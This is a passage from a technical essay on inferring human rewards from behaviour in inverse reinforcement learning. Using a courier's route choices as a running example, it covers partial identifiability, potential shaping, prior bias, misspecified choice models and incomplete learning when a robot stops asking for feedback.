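If w₁ and w₂ are in the same class, every likelihood ratio between them equals 1, which leaves

P(w₁ | data) / P(w₂ | data) = P(w₁) / P(w₂)

after any number of choices. Cromwell's rule is no help, because neither reward has zero probability. Consistency theorems avoid the problem by assuming it away: the theorem for inverse optimization, for example, requires situations varied enough to separate the truth from every rival.

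The same holds for whole distributions. We can divide what the observer wants to know into a part that the choices reveal and a remainder that they do not. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) explains that the distribution of the remainder, given the revealed part, is the same after any data set as it was before. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) describes this as a drawback of using Bayes' rule on such problems. A proper prior always produces a posterior, but for some quantities the posterior is the same as the prior.

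### A shortcut that always saves one minute

Let a be the courier's lawn aversion and c the time penalty per minute. The pavement's reward exceeds the shortcut's by a − c. With β = 1, the courier takes the pavement on a fraction σ(a − c) of trips. With unlimited data, we learn that this fraction is 73%, so a − c = 1, and every pair (a, c) that satisfies this equation fits the data equally well.

Suppose three observers have independent Gaussian priors on a and c, all with variance 1 but different means. The table shows their final estimates and the resulting predictions about a new shortcut that saves three minutes.

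| Prior means (lawn aversion, time cost) | Final estimates | Probability of pavement, one minute saved | Probability of pavement, three minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (5, 0) | (3, 2) | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The true weights are (2, 1), so only the second observer is right about the new shortcut. More trips of the old kind will never bring the other two closer to these weights, because with these priors the sum a + c is independent of the difference a − c, and learning the difference leaves the distribution of the sum unchanged. The first observer still expects a sum of 0, which with a difference of 1 gives expected weights of (0.5, −0.5).

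The posterior still has some uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, down from 1 at the start. Averaging the predictions over this uncertainty makes them less extreme (0.82, 0.32 and 0.09) but no less dependent on the prior. The first observer ends up 76% sure that the courier likes spending time on the way.

The data did change the estimates of the individual weights. The third observer's estimate of the lawn aversion fell from 5 to 3, because the difference between the weights was 5 under the prior but 1 according to the choices. The prior's variances determine how much of the correction goes to each weight. If the third observer's standard deviation had been 2 for the lawn aversion and 1 for the time cost, the estimates would have been 1.8 and 0.8 respectively, much closer to the truth.

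Hard limits in the prior can also let an observer learn about individual reward parameters when the choices reveal only a combination of them. Suppose the choices show that a − c = 1, where a is the lawn aversion and c is the time cost. An observer who rules out a negative time cost can then conclude that the lawn aversion is at least 1. This conclusion depends on the limit being correct, which these choices cannot test.

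If the courier never makes mistakes, the class is even larger. A courier who always takes the pavement reveals only that a is greater than c, so the posterior is the prior restricted to values where a is greater than c. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves a similar result for economic models in which the data restrict a parameter only through inequalities. The posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside the region where the inequalities hold, but stays above a positive constant inside it.

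One way to avoid favouring some members of a class is to report the whole class. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts the prior on the choice probabilities, which the data reveal, and then computes the set of parameters that could have produced them. For the courier, this gives the line a − c = 1 without favouring any point on it. But the line alone predicts nothing about the three-minute shortcut, because some pair on it fits any probability between 0 and 1.

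### Where equivalent rewards come from

#### Added constants and potential shaping

In a one-off decision, adding the same amount to the reward of every option doesn't affect the choice, and that amount can differ between situations. For example, if a courier hates working in the rain and a wet day makes both routes equally unpleasant, the choice of route doesn't reveal that dislike. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) derives this limit on what choices reveal for a general class of choice rules with the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model.

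In a sequence of decisions, the corresponding change is potential shaping. Pick any function h of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × E[ h(s′) ] − h(s).

Suppose h is 10 in a courtyard and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. The courier then gets a bonus of 9 for stepping into the courtyard and a penalty of 10 for stepping out one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it cancels the bonus. In general, shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by h(s), so the differences between actions don't change.

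If h is the same number everywhere, shaping adds a constant to every reward. This leaves behaviour unchanged only if the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. For example, if a trip ends at delivery and each minute counts as a step, adding 2 to the reward for every step makes longer routes more attractive.

Shaping leaves a lot of room. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the rewards compatible with given Boltzmann choice probabilities are exactly those of the form

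R(s,a) = V(s) − γ × E[ V(s′) ] + (1/β) × ln[ P(a|s) / max over b of P(b|s) ],

where V can be any function of the state. A map with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 rewards. Even perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities leaves 100 dimensions in which the prior never washes out.

Economists have long known that different reward functions can explain the same choices equally well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces their version of the problem to a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. Economists address it by choosing an anchor action and assuming its reward is known in every state. This singles out one reward function, but any assumed rewards for the anchor action would fit the choices equally well, so the data cannot show whether the assumed rewards are wrong.

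#### Scale

An observer can't infer the scale of the rewards if the person always takes the best action. If the person makes Boltzmann choices, an observer who knows β can infer the scale, but one who doesn't can infer only the product β × w, no matter how varied the routes are. This is a simple case of a wider ambiguity between what people want and how well they pursue it.

#### Places the person never goes

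If a person always takes the best action, their choices show only that the states off their path are not rewarding enough to be worth a detour. A Boltzmann chooser eventually tries everything within reach, so only unreachable states stay hidden. This can take a very long time, though, as with the courier with β = 10, who crossed the lawn about once in 22,000 trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in continuous spaces, too, under a choice model in which people value randomness, the choices determine the reward except for potential shaping and changes to never-visited states and actions.

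#### Which choice model hides what

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which changes to a reward have no effect on each kind of data. The table summarises the main cases for unlimited demonstrations in one environment.

| Change to the reward | Person always picks a best action | Boltzmann choices, β known | Boltzmann choices, β unknown |
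|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant, in a task that never ends | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Potential shaping | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Multiplying everything by a positive number | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Making a bad action even worse | Invisible | Visible | Visible, unless it only changes the scale |
| Changing rewards in states the person could reach but avoids | Mostly invisible | Visible, apart from shaping | Visible, apart from shaping and scale |
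| Changing rewards in unreachable states | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

### A uniform prior is not neutral about behaviour

Within a class of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, the prior alone determines their relative probabilities, so an observer with no preference needs a prior that introduces none. Ramachandran and Amir suggested the usual candidate, a uniform prior on a cube, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it favours some policies over others.

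The example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action stays there and the other leads to the second state. In the second state, both actions stay there. Each of the four rewards lies between −1 and 1, so the cube of possible rewards has a volume of 2⁴ = 16. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would give each a volume of 4.

If γ is close to 1, only the rewards that repeat for ever matter. The policy that stays in the first state and would choose the first action in the second state is then optimal if the reward for staying is at least as high as the reward for the first action, and the reward for the first action is at least as high as the reward for the other action in the second state. Three independent uniform numbers fall in this order one time in six, so the volume is 16/6 = 8/3 instead of 4. The two policies that stay have a combined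 probability of 1/3, and the two that leave have 2/3. Leaving is more probable because either of the two actions in the second state could have a high reward.

The cube prior is also biased under the Boltzmann model. With one state, two actions and β = 1, the rewards that produce a given choice probability form a line segment inside a square. The segment has length 2 (measured along one axis) if the person chooses each action half the time, but only 2 − ln 2 ≈ 1.31 if they choose one action two thirds of the time. If they choose one action more than 88% of the time, no reward in the square fits, so the prior excludes the true reward.

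#### Priors that treat policies equally

To remove the bias, Lazzati and Metelli put bounds on values and advantages instead of on the rewards themselves. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus that of the best action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. For a person who always acts optimally, any compatible reward has the form

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ × E[ V(s′) ] + A(s,a),

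where V is the optimal value of each state and A the advantage. The allowed values and advantages form a box. The formula maps this box into the space of rewards and stretches its volume by a factor that depends on the policy. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the bound on V for each policy to cancel the factor, and every deterministic policy ends up with the same volume. Under the Boltzmann model the factor is the same for all policies, so fixed bounds are enough, provided that no choice probability falls below a chosen minimum.

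A prior that is neutral in one environment can be biased in another. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a pair of two-state environments. In the original, both actions in the first state stay there, and their prior gives each an equal chance of being the better one. In the other, one of these actions leads to the second state instead. If both bounds are 1 and γ is close to 1, the same prior gives staying only about a 40% chance of being the better action. One advantage of the cube is that, averaged over all possible transition rules, it treats deterministic policies equally, though not Boltzmann ones.

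Treating policies equally also concerns the part of the prior that data can correct. If a prior wrongly expects the person to leave the first state, demonstrations in that environment will soon show that the person stays. These demonstrations don't change the relative weights of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, and many different weightings give every policy the same total volume. Lazzati and Metelli choose a uniform weighting, which they present as a mathematical tool rather than a belief about where people's rewards come from.

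#### The average reward of a class

Their choice makes the average easy to compute. As with the posterior mean of Ramachandran and Amir, a learner that has to act in a new environment minimises its average loss over the class by planning with the class's average reward, or centroid. Earlier methods approximated it by sampling. Under the new priors, V is as likely to be positive as negative, so the terms with V average out and only the advantages remain. For Boltzmann choices the centroid is, up to scale,

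R(s,a) = ln[ P(a|s) / max over b of P(b|s) ].

For a person who always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the action the person takes in each visited state, 0 for the other actions there, and the same constant for every action in unvisited states. The learner can estimate these values by counting choices. For the courier who takes the pavement on 73% of trips, the centroid is 0 for the pavement and −1 for the shortcut.

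In simulations on a 10×10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement actions, so that "left" moved right. The learner planned with the centroid and tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated states as far as possible. That is reasonable if the person cares about the actions themselves, but not if the person was trying to reach a particular place. The centroid gives the best average result over the class under a particular weighting, but that result may be far from best for the true reward.

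### Varied environments shrink the class

Data from new kinds of situations can distinguish between rewards that more data from the old ones cannot. Suppose the observers also watch the courier choose when the shortcut saves three minutes. The courier takes the pavement on 27% of these trips, so a − 3c = −1. Combined with a − c = 1, this has only one solution, a = 2 and c = 1. If the one-minute trips have already fixed a − c and the choices match their expected frequencies, the first observer needs about 34 three-minute trips to estimate the time cost to within 0.1 of the truth, and the third observer needs about 24.

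The new situations must combine the features in a different ratio. A route that crosses two lawns and saves two minutes reveals only 2(a − c), which the observers already know. A slightly different ratio helps, but not much. After 1,000 trips with each of two shortcuts, one saving 1 minute and the other 1.1, the sampling error of the estimated weight on time is still about 1.0, as large as the prior's standard deviation. With shortcuts that save 1 and 3 minutes, it is 0.05.

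*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves the general version for sequences of decisions. Observing a person in two environments typically determines the reward up to an added constant, provided the environments differ enough in their transition rules or in how strongly the person discounts the future. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that one can check by computing the rank of a matrix. With S states and A actions, each environment leaves one unknown value per state, so there are 2S unknowns. Both environments share the same reward, which gives S × A linear equations in these unknowns. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank 2S − 1. Small errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give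 a version for estimated transition rules.

No number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the person does. A potential that depends only on the weather changes the value of all actions equally, so observers cannot detect the courier's dislike of rain, however many cities they visit.

Restricting the reward to a few features makes it easier to identify, and Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case. If no combination of the features produces a constant, even the reward's additive constant can become identifiable. However, the restriction also raises the risk of excluding the true reward.

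#### Choosing what to observe

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a teacher who chooses what to show a learner. They treat feedback as error-free, so each piece gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and the class is the region where they all hold. They show that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves part of this region undecided. Their method first selects environments whose inequalities complement each other, then looks for low-effort feedback within them. With the same budget, the learned rewards lost significantly less value in new environments than rewards learned from uniformly chosen feedback.

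How much the region narrows also depends on the kind of feedback. In an example with five pieces of feedback, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed it the most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two stretches of behaviour narrowed it further than demonstrations did. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's comparisons follow the Boltzmann model with a known β, unlimited comparisons of stretches of any length determine the reward of every possible step. This removes even the ambiguity from potential shaping, because the person can judge the bonus for entering the courtyard separately from the penalty for leaving it. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because they show which stretch is better but not by how much.

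### When the ambiguity does no harm

A learner does not need the exact reward if the same action is best under every reward in the class. When the shortcut saves one minute, the pavement is best for all pairs with a − c = 1. If the learner also knows that c is positive, the pavement is best for every shortcut that saves a minute or less. When the shortcut saves more than a minute, the best route depends on c. For the three-minute shortcut, the pavement is better if c is below 0.5 and the lawn if c is above 0.5.

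Skalse and colleagues give a general condition under which ambiguity is harmless for a given use: any two rewards that produce the same data must also produce the same result in that use. In a fixed environment, planning the best policy meets this condition for most kinds of data, including Boltzmann demonstrations, because shaping and rescaling never change which policy is best. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles.

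The same ambiguity can do harm once the environment changes. Suppose the observer has attached the courtyard bonus of 9 to the action of turning left, which always led into the courtyard. If the gate moves and turning left now leads to the street, the learner still gets the bonus but never incurs the penalty for leaving the courtyard. A learner that plans with this reward would turn left far too often. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the action. Wherever the new transition rule differs from the old one, any choice of expected rewards for the actions is produced by some reward that explains the behaviour equally well, so the prior determines everything the learner does there. This result does not hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

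A learner therefore often doesn't need to identify the reward fully, although finding one that fits behaviour well in a single environment is often not enough. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that explains people's behaviour in two environments also yields an optimal policy in a third, even if that reward is not unique. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise aims to identify only the part of the reward that matters for the learner's decisions. The learner gets varied evidence by changing the environment that the other player faces.

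How much this ambiguity matters also depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner that only has to imitate somebody can use a reward that misrepresents the person's motives, as long as it leads to the right behaviour. Such a reward is a failure if the learner has to find out what the person wants. Even the scale of the rewards can matter. It never affects the best route for one courier, but it does affect the decision of a firm that adds up several couriers' rewards to choose who gets the route across the lawn.

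## When the model of human choice is wrong

A learner can converge on a false reward even if its prior allows for the true one and its evidence is varied enough to single it out. This can happen when people don't choose as the assumed choice model describes. The posterior concentrates on the reward that minimizes the KL divergence between people's actual choices and the choices the model predicts, and that reward may not be the true one.

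### A courier with a habit

Take the two routes of equal length again, with β = 1. This courier likes walking on grass, so the aversion is −1, and a courier who weighs the options each time would take the pavement on 27% of trips. But on some days this one takes the pavement out of habit, without weighing anything. If h is the share of such days, then

P(pavement) = h + (1 − h) × σ(−1).

The learner's model leaves out habits and assumes that P(pavement) = σ(a). With enough trips, the learner converges on the aversion a that reproduces the observed share of pavement trips. If the habit takes over on 20% of days, the courier is on the pavement 41.5% of the time, and the estimate converges on −0.34. At 60%, the share is 70.8% and the estimate converges on +0.88, so the learner infers that the courier dislikes grass. The estimate changes sign when the habit takes over on about 32% of days.

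In both cases the wrong aversion predicts the share of pavement trips perfectly. A good prior helps only for a while. The table shows a learner's estimates when its Gaussian prior is centred on the true value of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the courier takes the pavement exactly as often as expected.

| Trips | Estimate, habit on 20% of days | Estimate, habit on 60% of days |
|---|---|---|
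| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.76 | −0.30 |
| 100 | −0.44 | +0.59 |
| 1,000 | −0.35 | +0.85 |
| No limit | −0.34 | +0.88 |

With the 60% habit, the estimate has the wrong sign after about 19 trips. Halving the prior's standard deviation delays this to about 77 trips but doesn't prevent it. The prior washes out just as it did when the choice model was right, but this time a wrong estimate replaces a correct prior. After 1,000 trips the posterior's standard deviation is 0.07, so the learner is practically certain that the courier dislikes grass, and it would have done better to ignore the trips.

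The distortion is worse for people who otherwise choose reliably. When β is 10, a courier with the 20% habit takes the lawn on nearly all the other days. Under the Boltzmann model, someone this reliable would pick the worse route 20% of the time only if the routes were nearly equal in value, so a learner that knows β settles on −0.14.

### Which errors a choice model tolerates

Let f be the choice model that the learner assumes and g the one that the person follows. Each turns a reward into choice probabilities. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls f robust to misspecification with g under four conditions:

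- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. With unlimited data, the learner returns some R₁ that fits the behaviour produced by the true reward R₂, so this condition makes its answer good enough.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. The learner would therefore succeed if its model were right.
- Every behaviour that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- f and g are different.

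As before, two rewards are equivalent by the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by the stronger one if they rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard, recovering the right optimal policies, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error, even by the weaker standard. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition rule. But this result requires exactly the same optimal policies, and a nearly right discount factor might still give nearly right ones.

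A wrong β only rescales the reward, which is harmless as long as the learner allows the rescaled reward, a condition stated in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a courier's β is 3 but the learner assumes it is 1, an aversion of strength 1 looks like one of strength 3, which a uniform prior from −2 to 2 excludes.

The habit violates the condition for the weaker standard, because a courier who only slightly prefers the lawn takes the pavement most of the time. The learner gets the sign wrong for every courier whose aversion is between −0.51 and 0 if the habit is 20%, and for every courier who likes grass if it is 50% or more.

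#### When the prior is known

Some of those couriers may be very unlikely to exist. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sketches an extension for this case. Suppose the true reward lies in a set of "likely" rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learner returns a reward from this set whenever one fits. If the assumed model of choice, f, is robust to misspecification with the true model, g, on the likely set, then the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

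The same idea works for the courier. Suppose that the aversions in a firm follow the Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and that every courier has the 20% habit. About 14% of the couriers then fall between −0.51 and 0, and with enough trips the learner gets the sign right for the other 86%. (The paper's own condition is stricter. It requires the reward that fits to be a likely one too, and the −0.34 that fits a courier at −1 is in the range that the likely set has to leave out.)

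We can infer little about a Bayesian posterior from the guarantee, because 1 − δ is how often the learner is right across people, not how sure it is about one of them. If the observed courier's aversion is −0.3, the learner becomes nearly certain that it is +0.16, instead of keeping a 14% doubt. The value of δ also has to be calculated from the real distribution of rewards, so a learner with a wrong prior will miscalculate it.

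A prior that merely favours the right rewards doesn't help either. In their longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate prove that adding a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the data doesn't change which errors a choice model is robust to, by either standard. Robustness already requires every reward that fits to be equivalent to the true one, so when a model is robust, it doesn't matter which of them the rule picks. A rule also can't avoid a false reward when it is the only one that fits.

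### Inferring the choice model too

The learner could try to infer the habit along with the aversion. But when the routes are equally long, the choices determine only one number, the pavement's share of 70.8%. An aversion of −1 with a 60% habit produces that share, and so does an aversion of 0 with a 42% habit, or an aversion of 0.88 with no habit. Observing more choices on these routes therefore leaves the odds between these explanations where the prior set them.

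More varied trips would help the learner distinguish habit from aversion. Suppose the lawn saves three minutes on some days, and the learner is given that a minute is worth 1 unit to the courier. The courier with the 60% habit still takes the pavement on 61% of those days, but one with an aversion of 0.88 and no habit would take it on 11%. However, the learner can distinguish the two only because its model already specifies what form the habit takes.

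Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner cannot rule out any reward from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour and so includes all of a person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the behaviour given a reward is an average over planners, so it is undefined without a prior over planners.

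#### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A natural choice is a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person gets a reward for each action they in fact take, and greedily collects it.
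- The person gets a penalty for each action they in fact take, and perversely seeks it out.

All three absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour amount to a program for producing it, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three is only slightly longer than that description. A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

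Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't even settle whether they want a thing or want to avoid it. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same and the program that describes it is hardly longer.

The result about reversed signs needs only a programming language in which negation is short. The claim that realistic explanations are much longer than absurd ones is less secure. It is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Explanations that are "about as short" as each other can also have very different prior probabilities. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a ten-bit difference means odds of about 1,000 to 1, though the shorter explanation need not be the true one.

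The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions. Either theory will do, because we only want the predictions. But a learner that acts for somebody needs the right reward, and a reversed one would lead it to do the worst it can. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned by observing behaviour. They think a few may be enough, and that people must already share some, since people often agree about each other's motives.

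### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions help. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

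The experiment used twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14×14 grids. One planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows the share of achievable reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over the demonstrators.

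| Method | Share of achievable reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann choices | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The last row shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe arising in practice. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the method recovered almost nothing of value. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour, correctly predicting 72% of the perfect planner's actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner.

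Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the neural network plans imprecisely, and they conclude that the resulting loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the achievable reward and the learned planners recovered about 87%. The full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact algorithm failed badly on several of the noisy demonstrators and averaged only 72% over all twelve.

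*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the imprecise planner by training a network on tasks with known rewards to infer the reward directly from behaviour. The method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator in the 2019 benchmark. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the network inferred the reward from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

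Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the network's output approaches the posterior mean reward as the number of training tasks grows. The prior and the choice model behind this posterior both come from the training tasks, so both can still be wrong. If few couriers in the training data like grass, the network starts with a low prior probability that a courier likes it. The guarantee no longer applies if the new couriers' habits differ from those in the training data.

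Other researchers keep an explicit choice model and make it more flexible. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) infers both the reward and the person's beliefs about the environment, using a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people's behaviour stays the same over time, and models somebody who is still learning.

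### How accurate the choice model has to be

No choice model will be exactly right, so the learner needs small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about this. Both concern the maximum likelihood estimate, but a posterior with a full-support prior normally converges to the same estimate.

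The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are as close as we like to the assumed model's, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think a real person is unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

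The encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL.

Here KL is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the assumed model predicts for the true reward. The number c is a lower limit on how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the weights change. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's real choice rule has this curvature. The courier's habit violates that assumption, but with unlimited data the curvature of the assumed model is enough.

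For the courier with β = 1, c is about 0.197. The 20% habit causes a divergence of 0.05 nats, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.71, and it is off by 0.66. The 60% habit causes a divergence of 0.42 nats, so the estimate can be off by at most 2.06, and it is off by 1.88. A better choice model therefore leads to a more accurate reward estimate, although the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit on the error. The bound is much weaker for reliable people, because their choices give the log-likelihood little curvature. If several rewards predict the same behaviour, c is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error at all.

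Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise the bound for assuming that a single reward fits best and for measuring error by the distance between weights. Doubling every weight changes that distance but not the ranking of policies. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, does not depend on the rewards' scale, and is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, a choice model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward cannot guarantee a small error, however slightly the actual behaviour departs from the model.

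The courier example shows why, and also why the result is sometimes less serious than it sounds. Aversions of 0.01 and −0.01 imply pavement on 50.25% and 49.75% of trips. A tiny departure from the model can shift one percentage to the other, which reverses the inferred ranking of the routes. But for this courier, the wrong route is only 0.01 units worse per trip.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for discount factors, where the losses can be large. In the courtyard example, suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.9 but the true value is 0.91. With a potential of h, the bonus for entering is 0.9h, and under the learner's assumption the discounted penalty for leaving cancels it. At the true discount factor, the penalty is worth 0.91h at the moment of entry, so each visit loses 0.01h. That is 0.1 units if h = 10 and 100 units if h = 10,000, and the choices don't limit how large h can be.

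A prior can limit the size of the potential. A Gaussian prior on the rewards, for example, makes a potential of 10,000 extremely improbable, and more data doesn't weaken this part of the prior's influence. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction.

Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount factor on the KL divergence, but the bound is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of up to 8.9 nats. Even a model that guesses uniformly among the four actions is never more than 1.4 nats from the truth.

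Their experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how their actions worked, or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the choice model. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed choice model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy, the inferred reward became more accurate. Each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so none could produce the ambiguity behind the result on discount factors.

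## When the learner's own decisions limit what it learns

In the examples so far, the courier kept making trips and the observer kept watching, whatever the observer believed. The convergence theorems rely on evidence continuing to arrive, but a learner that acts on its beliefs can stop it. A delivery robot that takes over the courier's trips no longer sees which routes the courier would choose. It gets new evidence only if it asks the courier, or lets the courier make trips again and watches.

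Bayes' rule works as before. As Simchowitz and colleagues note, the posterior after a given history doesn't depend on the method by which the learner chose its actions. The amount of evidence does depend on it. The expected log-odds in favour of the truth are now

prior log-odds + KL₁ + KL₂ + KL₃ + …,

where each term is the KL divergence between the truth and a rival for whatever the learner observes in that round. The term is zero whenever the robot simply makes the delivery itself. The prior washes out only if the sum grows without limit, and a learner that asks a few times and then stops keeps it finite.

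### A question that never seems worth asking

Suppose the right route is worth 1 to the courier and the wrong one −1, but the robot never sees these payoffs. Before any trip, it can ask the courier, who answers truthfully. Asking subtracts 0.01 from the trip's payoff. The courier dislikes walking on grass, but the robot's prior assigns a probability of 0.001 to this and 0.999 to the courier liking it.

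If the robot doesn't ask, it crosses the lawn and expects 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998 per trip. If it knew the answer, it would get 1, so perfect information is worth 0.002 per trip. One answer helps on every later trip too, so its total value is 0.002/(1 − γ) for a robot with discount factor γ. That exceeds the 0.01 the robot loses by asking only if γ is above 0.8. A robot with a lower discount factor doesn't ask. Because the trip teaches it nothing, it faces the same calculation the next day and never asks. The courier then loses 2 units on every trip because the robot avoided a one-time loss of 0.01.

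The prior didn't exclude the truth here, and a single answer would have corrected it. In general, a robot that assigns the truth probability p asks only if 2p/(1 − γ) is greater than the cost of asking. The table shows the resulting threshold for p and what the courier loses if the robot's prior is just below it.

| Discount factor | Smallest prior probability at which the robot asks | Courier's discounted loss if it never asks |
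|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 400 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,000 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 20,000 | 200 |

A more patient robot gets stuck less often, but it loses more when it does. For every discount factor below 1, some positive prior probabilities are too small for the robot to correct.

Unreliable answers make the problem worse. If the courier's answers are right only 73% of the time, one answer can raise the probability of the truth from 0.001 to at most 0.0027. The robot would cross the lawn whichever answer it got, so a single answer has no value to it. A robot that considers one question at a time would not ask even if asking reduced its reward by only a millionth of a unit. It would have to plan a series of questions to see any value in the first.

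The robot's behavior is sensible given its prior. If one courier in 1,000 disliked grass and γ were 0.5, asking every courier would reduce reward by 0.01 per courier and bring an average benefit of only 0.004. Not asking harms only the rare courier who dislikes grass, and the robot has no observation from which it could tell that it is serving that courier.

### Incomplete learning

Economists and statisticians have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly as bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picked. They call learning incomplete when the learner's beliefs converge without reaching the truth. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) showed that a learner's beliefs converge under general conditions, but may not concentrate on the true parameters.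 In some of its examples, the optimal plan for a learner that discounts the future leads to incomplete learning.

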